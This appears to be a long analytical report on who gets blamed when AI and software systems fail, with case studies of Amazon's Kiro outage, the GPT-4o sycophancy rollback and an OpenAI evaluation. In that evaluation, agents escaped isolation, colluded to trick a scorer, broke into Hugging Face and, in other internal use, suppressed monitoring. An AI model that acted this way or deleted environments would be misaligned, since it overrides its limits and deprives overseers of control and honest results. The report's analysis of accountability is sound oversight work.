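Bartling and Fischbacher could predict punishment fairly well from how much each person's action had raised the chance of the unfair outcome. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the insurer will launch an unsafe system. The operating officer raises it to 90 per cent by handing the decision to an engineering manager who almost never misses a deadline, and the manager raises it to 100 per cent by approving the launch. The officer has added 50 percentage points and the manager only 10, but colleagues who see only the manager's sign-off may blame the manager for the whole decision.

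The experiment fits this manager better than it fits a maintainer. The second player could have chosen the fair split, and gained four points by choosing the unfair one instead. A maintainer who inherits a system after launch had no such choice and usually gains nothing from the launch, so people would have less reason to punish them, if they know how the maintainer came to be responsible for the system.

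### How employers treat staff after an incident

Most of these experiments have a serious limitation: they measure how strangers judge a short story. The story tells participants who did what, whereas a manager investigating a real outage has to find that out, often knows the people involved, and may have approved the launch. Giving someone 80 points of blame in an online survey is also very different from firing them.

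Evidence from real workplaces is scarce and indirect. Engineers studied by Repenning and Sterman and ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues feared punishment for speaking up. But neither study measures how often employers punish the operator of a failed system compared with the person who launched it.

Uber's response to the Tempe crash is slightly more encouraging. According to the NTSB, the company put a second operator back in its test cars, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made the Volvo's emergency braking available again. Uber reversed some of its own decisions instead of treating the crash as one driver's mistake, but it is unclear from these changes whether anyone who made those decisions faced consequences.

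Unlike mock jurors, employers may also have a commercial reason to blame a person. A company that sells an AI tool can protect the tool's reputation by finding that an employee misused it. This is one reason to look closely at the evidence when a company such as Amazon attributes an outage involving its own coding agent to user error.

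## Three failures traced from decision to blame

After a real failure, many of the facts come from a company with a reputation to protect or from anonymous employees. The public record of three failures at Amazon and OpenAI is still good enough to examine who gained from going ahead, who gave warnings, who had to make repairs, who took the blame and what changed.

### Amazon's coding agent and a misconfigured role

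In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an interruption two months earlier at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The newspaper cited four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Amazon quickly published a rebuttal, and GeekWire described both accounts.

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped working | An AWS system, for 13 hours | One service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
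| Why | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" the system ran in | Somebody had misconfigured a role, the setting that controls what a user may do |
| Whether AI was at fault | Engineers had let the agent work without human intervention, according to a senior employee | No, it was user error that could have happened with any tool |
| Whether it had happened before | AI tools had been involved in two recent disruptions, according to several employees | The other event was not at AWS but elsewhere in Amazon |

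The two accounts are mostly compatible and differ mainly over which factor to call the cause. Amazon confirms that it had an interruption in December, and did not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro had deleted the environment. The claims about the deletion and the 13 hours come from the unnamed sources.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* gives more of Amazon's defence. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence, because an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand.

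That is true, but it doesn't show how likely an engineer would have been to do it. If, to use invented numbers, one engineer in 1,000 would respond to a fault by deleting the whole environment, and an agent would do so one time in 50, the same careless permission would be 20 times as dangerous with the agent. According to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, Amazon had seen no compelling evidence that such incidents were more common with AI tools, but the company released no data that would let anyone check.

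Neither account identifies who configured the role, so it is also unclear who made the user error. If the engineer gave Kiro extra permissions to avoid its requests for approval, Amazon's description is fair. If another team set up the role and the engineer did not know how much it allowed, the engineer was much closer to a moral crumple zone.

Amazon had reasons to want engineers to use Kiro. It launched the agent in July 2025 and sells subscriptions to it. According to Engadget, it also set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use among its own staff and tracked their progress. Engineers help to meet that goal when they give Kiro a task, but not when they decide that a task is too risky for it. There is no evidence, however, that the goal influenced anyone's decision in December.

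No public account describes a warning before the interruption. The senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages had been "small but entirely foreseeable", but that is easier to say in hindsight. No one has described the work of restoring the service, which AWS engineers presumably did.

Amazon then introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production. Peer review makes it harder for one person's mistake to cause an outage, so Amazon evidently saw a weakness in its own arrangements as well as in one employee's conduct. Amazon doesn't always blame people for outages. Two months before the Kiro interruption, a much more serious AWS outage disrupted services such as Snapchat and Venmo for 15 hours, and the company attributed it to a bug in its automation software. Unlike that software, Kiro is something Amazon has to persuade customers to trust.

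### Amazon's shop in March 2026

The argument resumed three weeks later, when Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week. In one, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's technology, used a weekly meeting to examine what had gone wrong.

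A document prepared for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times, which had seen both versions, reported that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* reports that an internal document obtained by Business Insider tied a store outage to Q, another of Amazon's AI assistants.

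Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, but Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI".

This is hard to accept if "cause" includes everything that contributed to the failure. The tool gave bad advice and the engineer acted on it. The engineer may still deserve some blame for not checking, and so may whoever was supposed to keep the wiki up to date, if anyone was. Updating an internal wiki is the kind of upkeep that Repenning and Sterman found people skipping under pressure. An outdated page may do little harm while staff know to ignore it, but an AI tool can pass its contents to someone who doesn't know they are outdated.

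Amazon took slightly more responsibility this time, saying its own systems had allowed the team's error to have a broader impact than it should have. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* compared the February response to "firing the lifeguards and then blaming the swimmers for drowning". Amazon had laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October and another 16,000 in January, but no one has shown that the cuts contributed to any of these failures.

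Accounts of what changed after March conflict. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* treated this as a new rule. Amazon denied it, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). The Financial Times was quoting an internal email about the meeting's agenda, so Treadwell may have proposed the rule without Amazon adopting it. CNBC separately reported that Treadwell had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site and acknowledged that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

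A rule like this would give senior engineers a lot of work. If five junior colleagues each submitted four AI-assisted changes a day, and each change took 15 minutes to check, a senior engineer would spend five hours a day checking them. Someone with that workload would probably start to skim, and would then be the person who had approved the next faulty change.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

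OpenAI responded very differently to a failure in April 2025. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and, by OpenAI's description, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025).

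Before the launch, the update did well in most automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it, said its behavior "felt" slightly off.

According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, though some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company did not require models to pass a test for it before release. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and a few people's impressions. It went with the metrics, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

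The testers were in a similar position to the intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, who had to prove that slowing down a product would be worthwhile. People give little weight to a vague feeling that something is wrong when a metric is favourable. But this metric was especially poor evidence of whether the testers were right, because people tend to like flattery. Testing the update on a million users would have measured its popularity more precisely without showing whether it was good for them.

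OpenAI thinks a similar problem had arisen during training. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes. Each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The result resembles the distortion that Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts in people.

The people who approved the launch may have had a more specific warning from testers than OpenAI's posts suggest. In November 2025 the New York Times reported, citing employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users and had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy.

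OpenAI stood to gain from an update that people enjoyed, because they would be more likely to keep using ChatGPT. It also had to fix the model. Late on the Sunday after the launch, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Meanwhile, users could do little except complain or stop trusting the answers. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

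OpenAI accepted the blame and attributed the failure to its decision to launch. It did not fault the testers for being vague or the users for giving misleading ratings. In Bovens's terms, the organisation answered as a whole. It neither named nor announced any consequences for whoever had overruled the testers. Whether the testers got credit for being right also matters, because people who object to a popular launch and get no credit for it may keep quiet next time.

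OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence of them was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try updates early and announce even small changes. The promise to block launches matters most, because it would allow a launch to be stopped on the basis of testers' impressions, which had not been possible in April. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has kept this promise, because they usually don't hear about launches that testers prevent.

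### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious of the three failures began during a safety test in July 2026. OpenAI had reduced its agents' safeguards to measure their full ability to attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

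OpenAI was measuring what a dangerous model can do, which is preventive work, and it would have been more reckless to release the model without doing so. This complicates the idea that builders take risks for the sake of a launch. The failure also shows that a system can harm outsiders before anyone puts it into production. Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation but had to deal with an intruder in its servers.

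METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the evaluation. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

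The report is detailed about the agents but not about the people responsible for them, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to limit it to how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Its scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's own investigation. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although the agents continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after that.

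METR took no payment from OpenAI, and the investigators say the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Their limited remit is a bigger concern than their independence. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could examine Uber's decisions as well as the driver's, but METR's team could not assess the decisions that had left the agents with so much freedom. We therefore cannot judge from its report how much blame any manager deserves.

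In late July, METR had called for companies to log incidents like this one and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious, or at least review the results. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to ask what had motivated the AI's misbehavior and how training and deployment had produced those motives. The answers could help prevent another attack, but investigators could find them in full without learning whether anyone had objected to the evaluation.

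OpenAI may have had warning signs. Greenblatt notes that, according to an OpenAI presentation, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Either staff knew about the boards at the time and had two months to act, or they did not know because monitoring failed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

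### Pauses, reviews and outside assessors

OpenAI delayed some of its work in response. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It also tightened the isolation of its research systems. Despite these measures, there was another escape, in which one of OpenAI's most capable models gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of those models from 20 September to 1 October.

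During that second pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of such training before continuing it. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this standard aspirational because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse.

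The company described its new arrangements in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also has to pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

The review before staff use is particularly important because employees can give a model access to real systems long before the public can use it. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents already in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's review will be much stronger if reviewers can stop a model that managers have already approved, as the US Weather Service did with GFS version 15, and if saying no does not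 damage their careers.

In August the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. Spreading the work could bring it closer to the teams that build models, but it could also make it harder to establish, after another failure, who should have objected.

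### Three dismissals and a lawsuit

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details.

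Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

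Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Judging this would require knowing what the researchers shared and how OpenAI had treated other employees who had shared similar material, and neither is public.

This case shows how dismissals might affect whether people warn of the next failure, rather than how operators get blamed for one, since OpenAI did not accuse the three researchers of causing the break-in. The researchers feared that the company's communication about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Employees can become more cautious about talking to an outside investigator even if they don't know who was right.

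OpenAI has since given outsiders a more formal role. On 16 November it announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements include protocols for discussions with employees, settling disputes and publishing results. A clear protocol could protect both sides from the kind of argument Korbak described, if it lets employees raise problems their managers would prefer to keep quiet.

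California sued OpenAI the same day. Attorney General Bonta had started a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. It wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices the state considers unlawful, Boone reports. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta's office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

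Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and said it was one of 80 known incidents, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). His explanation is close to the theory that visible progress crowds out prevention, but so far it is one side's allegation. A court could require OpenAI to produce emails and planning documents that would test it.

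OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, which partly supports this reply. But a company should plan for a risk that its whole industry knows about. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and evidence of similar incidents elsewhere helps support that claim if OpenAI knew about them before July.

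### Why the blame fell in different places

| | Amazon and Kiro, 2025 | GPT-4o, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before the failure | None on record | Documented, from expert testers | Alleged by California |
| Amazon's or OpenAI's explanation | A user's error | Its own decision to launch | Misaligned models, running with reduced safeguards |
| Other people's explanation | Unnamed employees: an agent that engineers left unsupervised | Unnamed employees: managers who preferred metrics to a warning | California: a culture that put growth first |
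| Main change afterwards | Documented: peer review. Disputed: senior sign-off | Promised: testers' concerns can block a launch | Documented: training pauses, reviews and outside assessors |

Only the Amazon case resembles the pattern in which blame falls on operators, and only partly. Amazon publicly blamed an employee for an interruption that its own product and permissions had helped cause. But it did not name the employee, there is no public evidence that it punished anyone, and it changed its procedures. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI blamed the people who had decided to launch, which is the opposite of the pattern.

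One likely reason for the difference is that an engineer stood between Kiro and the damage, so Amazon could point to a human mistake. GPT-4o had no operator between it and its users. The update did what OpenAI had released it to do, and anyone with a ChatGPT account could see the result. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents acted without a person approving each step, and OpenAI attributed the attack to misaligned models. If this explanation is right, companies may blame operators less as agents become more independent, because there will be fewer operators to blame. They may blame the AI instead, which would not help identify the person who decided how much freedom to give it.

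How a company explains a failure probably also depends on what it would gain or lose by admitting a mistake. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in about a day, and admitting a mistake may have helped it win back annoyed users. Accepting that Kiro was at fault would have given Amazon's customers a reason not to buy it. After the attack on Hugging Face, anything OpenAI said about its own decisions could become evidence in court. None of this proves that either company chose its explanation for commercial reasons, since its staff may have believed what it said.

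All three stories barely mention the people who did the repairs. OpenAI described what its staff did on the Sunday and Monday after the GPT-4o launch, but did not say who they were or whether anyone thanked them. This fits the complaint that maintainers get little credit, but companies usually write about their employees this way, and the omission does not show who got a bonus or a promotion.

Three cases cannot show how common any of this is, especially since these became well known because they were unusual or embarrassing. Even in a random sample of three AI failures, if one fitted the pattern, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 1 to 91 per cent. Companies' own records would be far more useful. Amazon says it has reviewed its failures for more than two decades through a process called Correction of Error, which produces written reviews that engineers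 call postmortems. With access to a few hundred of them, a researcher could count how often Amazon traced a failure to the person at the keyboard and how often to the person who approved the launch.

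## Ways to make builders answer for what they launch

When the insurer's claims sorter failed, the data scientists who had built it were busy with another project, and the maintainer who took the call had never had a chance to reject the sorter. A company can address this problem by making builders deal with the consequences of a launch, or by giving other people the power to object beforehand. Software companies and banks have tried both, but they have written far more about how their arrangements operate than about how well they work.

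### Putting builders on call

Amazon gave each of its services a single team that decided what the service should do, designed it, built it and ran it. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, explained the rule, "You build it, you run it," in ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Werner Vogels*. Under the traditional arrangement, developers handed finished software to an operations department and forgot about it.

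The rule gives builders a personal reason to prevent failures, because the alarm will wake them. It should therefore raise q(1 − m), the share of an averted loss that reaches the builders as credit in the ten-week example. A weaker version may also help. At the photo-sharing site Flickr, the operations team answered the alarms and called a developer only when it could not solve the problem itself. Even so, Safari Books Online's *On-call Developers* describes the wish to avoid a call at 3 a.m. on a Sunday as a powerful incentive.

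Vogels said that the policy had greatly improved quality, but gave no figures. In a comment quoted in intertwingly's *Collapsing the Stack* (2006), he admitted that it was "painful at times". Google's *SRE Engagement Model* describes a case in more detail. Site reliability engineers, Google's specialist maintainers, had supported an important data pipeline for a decade, but their relationship with its developers broke down while the developers were building a replacement. Google disbanded two reliability teams and made the developers responsible for running both systems. The developers knew the old system better and fixed its problems faster, though they struggled to learn how to run it. They also gained control over priorities, so the improvement may not have come from being on call.

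Small teams can struggle to follow Amazon's rule. Google calculates in *Being On-Call* that a team at one site needs at least eight engineers to provide round-the-clock cover if two people are always on call and nobody is on call for more than a quarter of their time. The insurer had only two data scientists. Google also found that an average incident takes six hours to repair, investigate and write up, so five incidents in a week would take up most of one person's time.

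Being on call also helps only if something raises an alarm. The claims sorter's servers never stopped, so its builders could have been on call for all seven months without getting an alert. They would have learned more from regular contact with customers, which was another part of Amazon's policy.

Another problem, raised in the intertwingly post, is that the rule favours developers who avoid depending on other people's software. Avoiding dependence may keep a system simple, but it can also lead a team to rebuild something that colleagues already maintain well. Most teams building AI agents cannot avoid it, because they rent their models from companies whose engineers are not on the team's rota.

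### Reviews that let maintainers refuse

According to *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, Google's reliability engineers conduct a production readiness review before they take over a service from its developers. One to three engineers study the service and its past incidents. They check, for example, whether an update could affect too many users at once and whether every failure that users can see triggers a suitable alert. The two teams then agree on improvements and make them together. The reviewers train their colleagues, who gradually take over the service.

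According to Hilton (2017), in *Making the most of an SRE service takeover*, the reliability engineers may also receive the service's alerts for a week before the handoff and judge whether each one matters and has a clear response. The developers normally keep their own on-call rota after the handoff so they can help with unfamiliar failures.

If a service becomes too troublesome, the reliability engineers can hand it back to its developers. Google says this is rare, and Hilton calls it "the nuclear option". In his example, a service that used to produce 20 to 30 alerts a week now produces 100. The engineers offer its developers four choices: change the service less often, make the alerts less sensitive, give up support for two other services, or give up support for this one. Developers who want someone else to respond to their alerts therefore have to keep the service in good condition.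 NOAA's readiness levels also require approval from the operator or user, but before routine use begins.

Google's basic review usually covers a service that has already launched, so if the reliability engineers refuse to take it over, its developers keep running it. This protects the engineers from a bad handoff but may not protect users. If the insurer's maintainer had refused to take over the sorter, it could have stayed in production with nobody watching it. A refusal protects customers only if it also stops the launch or ensures that the builders look after the system properly.

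Reviewers are also scarce. Google reports that each takeover required two or three engineers and typically lasted two or three quarters. At that rate, a group of 12 reviewers could complete five to 12 takeovers a year. If coding agents allowed the rest of the company to start a new service every week, most services would go unreviewed. Google responded to the shortage by involving reliability engineers earlier and by giving developers standard components with good practices built in. The second edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, the book that describes these reviews, also covers the effects of AI.

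The power to object to a launch can make users less safe. Google's anti-abuse developers needed to respond to attacks quickly, but their reliability engineers kept asking for more analysis of each new protection. The company created a team of developers with production experience and moved the protections onto shared infrastructure. Google says that new protections then launched faster without harming reliability. It gives no measurements, but the case shows that the harm from a delay depends on what the launch is for.

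Relying on highly skilled specialists can cause a different problem. An article published by the computing association USENIX argues that leaving on-call work to an elite group makes a company more tolerant of complicated systems, and recommends spreading the work across all qualified engineers. This would expose more builders to the faults they create, but it would also put less experienced people in charge of some emergencies.

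### Error budgets

A service can pass its review and then get worse. Error budgets give developers a continuing reason to prevent this. Managers set a target, such as having a service available 99.9 per cent of the time, and the remaining 0.1 per cent is the budget, which allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in 30 days. Developers can release changes only while some of the budget remains.

Google's *Embracing Risk* says the company judges developers largely on speed and reliability engineers on reliability. The error budget makes reliability matter to both, because releases stop when it is spent, so developers who want to launch next month have a reason to test this month. But a builder who has moved to another project loses nothing when the old one can't release changes, so O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* goes too far in saying that the budget resolves the conflict between the two groups' incentives.

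A six-hour outage, like the one at Amazon's shop in March 2026, would use more than eight months of this allowance (360 ÷ 43.2 = 8.3), but the resulting freeze on releases could last only about four weeks. Under the sample policy in *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a team stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes if it has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks. After four weeks the outage no longer counts, so the freeze ends if nothing else has gone wrong. A one-hour outage would also exceed the budget and lead to a freeze of about the same length. The policy therefore gives developers a good reason to stay within the budget, but little extra reason to shorten a long outage.

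Google says that many of its products use error budgets to control releases. This is good evidence that the system is workable at a company with excellent monitoring, but it doesn't show how many failures the budgets prevent. Google also acknowledges that the budgets work only if reliability engineers can stop a launch. Even then, a team that keeps using up its budget can ask for a lower reliability target. Lowering the target from 99.9 to 99.5 per cent would increase the monthly downtime allowance from 43 minutes to 216 without fixing anything.

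A freeze can also cause failures. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up, and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable when the freeze ends. The pause helps only if developers spend it on reliability. Thurgood's policy requires them to do so when their own code or procedures caused the problem.

### Counting bad decisions instead of downtime

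The claims sorter never went down, so an ordinary error budget would have remained untouched while honest customers waited in the fraud queue. Several recent proposals would count bad AI outputs instead. *The CASE Framework* (2026) sets the allowance for an AI agent as

allowed failures = (1 − target) × number of decisions

If the insurer handles 4,000 claims a day and aims to decide 99.5 per cent of them correctly, it would allow 20 bad decisions a day. As an agent uses up its allowance, it needs human approval for more of its decisions. This suits AI better than a release freeze, because drift can make a model worse even when nobody has changed it.

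*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) scores failures by severity, giving three points to a critical failure, two to a high one, one to a medium one and half a point to a low one. It suggests a limit of five points per 1,000 requests for customer-facing systems, including claims assistants. That would allow the insurer 20 points a day, enough for six critical failures, or about 2,200 a year. The scale treats one critical failure as equivalent to six low-severity ones. An insurer that considers leaving a customer with a hole in the roof for weeks much worse than sending six clumsy letters would need a steeper scale or a separate limit for serious harm.

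Measuring these failures is much harder than measuring downtime. Google's monitoring system can detect whether a server has answered, but *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) points out that ordinary telemetry does not reveal false statements or logical mistakes. Somebody has to judge the output, and people may disagree for months about the correct answer to an insurance claim.

The insurer could ask adjusters to check a random 100 claims a day, which would take 25 hours of work at 15 minutes each. If the sorter made one serious mistake per 1,000 claims, the adjusters would expect to find three in a month. But three mistakes in 3,000 claims would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000 (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The company could pay for a month of checking and still not know whether it had met a target of one per 1,000.

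An AI judge could check every claim more cheaply. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model grade the severity of agents' errors from 0 to 10. But the judge can be wrong, and may miss the same things as the system it is judging. Google's reliability engineers therefore calibrate automatic labels against cases that human experts have verified, according to *AI in SRE* by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues. An insurer would need to do this too, and should not let the builders alone decide which of their model's decisions count as failures.

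### Validators with the standing to object

Banks have long had people other than a model's builders check it. In the United States, the main guidance was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

Under the guidance, developers choose the data and methods and test the model. The business managers who own and use the model need to understand its limits and can question unexpected results. Validators, who normally start work before the model is first used, examine its design and compare its outputs with what later happened. Internal auditors check that this process works but do not repeat it.

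Good validation involves what the regulators call "effective challenge". The challengers need enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Many of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed lacked that standing. At the insurer, a validator with all three could have asked how the data scientists had chosen the 200 test claims, then insisted on a test using claims with incomplete paperwork.

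A validator who gets no credit for the launch has less reason than a builder to overlook a fault. The guidance notes that developers and validators may have conflicting incentives and recommends clear accountability. But validators will tend to object too often if managers blame them for approving a bad model and never notice what is lost by delaying a good one.

The regulators say the guidance reflects fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, but this doesn't show that validated models fail less often. Testing whether they do would be hard because banks validate their most important models more carefully. Those models might still cause more serious losses than the rest, even if validation prevented many failures.

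The 2026 guidance also gives banks considerable freedom. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. An urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, if the bank warns users and considers extra controls, but executives could presumably claim such a need for most launches.

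The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so banks must decide for themselves how to control them. The regulators expect to ask for information about these systems, according to KPMG (2026). For now, the banking model covers a tool like the claims sorter better than an agent that writes to customers or moves their money.

### When sign-off becomes a ritual

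Validation is practical for a model that changes a few times a year. For software that changes many times a day, companies usually have a colleague sign off on changes. Having their name on the record gives the colleague a reason to look for faults, but they also need time to look.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that coding agents can take this time away. When people and agents produce changes that need approval much faster than a reviewer can understand them, the reviewer still has the authority to approve them, but approval becomes a "ritual review" that relies on signals such as a message that all automated tests have passed.

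If a reviewer has six hours a day for reviews and needs 30 minutes to understand a typical change, H is 12 a day.

| Changes submitted each day (G) | Hours needed to understand them | Minutes available for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 36 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 |
| 24 | 12 | 15 |
| 60 | 30 | 6 |

The company needs five reviewers to handle 60 changes a day, but in its records one person appears to be doing the job. The problem is hard to see there because an approval after six minutes looks the same as one after 30. Amazon's reported sign-off rule could have run into the same limit.

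Romanchuk and Bondar report no data, and their examples are schematic. They claim that meaningful review collapses at some threshold instead of declining gradually, but a sensible reviewer with six hours for 60 changes could spend five reading the ten riskiest carefully and one skimming the rest. They also argue that adding automated tests makes matters worse, because reviewers look at the test results instead of the code. Reviewers may understand the code less as a result, but the tests can still catch faults, so users could be safer even if nobody could honestly take responsibility for each change.

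Older research gives the argument some support. Farrag and Saber cite a study of three open-source projects that found more defects after release in components whose changes had received little participation in review. This correlation predates coding agents, and it may arise because careless teams both write worse code and review it less. They also cite a Microsoft study in which only 14 per cent of review comments concerned defects, so even a reviewer with plenty of time may be looking for something other than defects.

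Romanchuk and Bondar say a company can limit changes to what people can understand, make someone answerable for a batch of changes or a whole system, or let software approve changes and accept responsibility for them as an organisation. The second option seems the most promising for routine work, especially if the person responsible can stop releases when the system's error budget runs out. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also expect line-by-line review to turn into rubber-stamping as the volume of code grows four to ten times. They propose that engineers approve designs and safety rules before an agent writes the code, and that a separate agent define the tests.

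Another solution would be to make mistakes easy to undo, since Romanchuk and Bondar's argument concerns decisions that are irreversible or would do serious harm if wrong. But heavy use of agents makes this harder too. If dozens of changes follow a faulty one, going back to the version before it may also remove later security fixes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore recommend switches that turn off one feature without undoing everything else.

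### Postmortems without blame

Google requires its reliability engineers to write a postmortem after a significant incident, giving a full timeline and focusing on events instead of people. Thurgood's sample policy requires a postmortem whenever a single incident uses more than 20 per cent of a four-week error budget, which is about eight minutes of downtime at 99.9 per cent availability. Under that policy, the postmortem must include at least one top-priority repair.

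The purpose is to get honest information. An engineer who expects punishment has good reason to leave out an embarrassing command or blame the software. At the carmaker Repenning and Sterman studied, for example, engineers hid defects until a colleague had to admit one first. Google reports success with its approach to mistakes, but adds that "your mileage may vary" and gives no comparison with teams that assign blame.

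One objection is that removing blame could also remove accountability. Bovens's definition of accountability requires that an actor may face consequences, so a postmortem that can never lead to any provides only an explanation. Builders might then repeat careless launches, knowing that each postmortem will examine the system and that they will face no consequences.

Thurgood's policy partly answers this objection by making teams accountable for repairs. If one type of outage uses more than a fifth of a quarter's budget, the team must put a top-priority repair in its next quarterly plan. Google publishes these plans within the company and holds teams to them. A team that keeps putting off the repair therefore has to explain why, even though its engineers can admit mistakes safely.

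This works well for honest mistakes, but it can be too lenient on the people who approved a launch. Blame depends heavily on where an account of a failure begins, so a fair postmortem should start with the decision to launch and record what those who approved it knew. Their superiors can then judge that decision separately, without punishing the maintainer for describing what happened.

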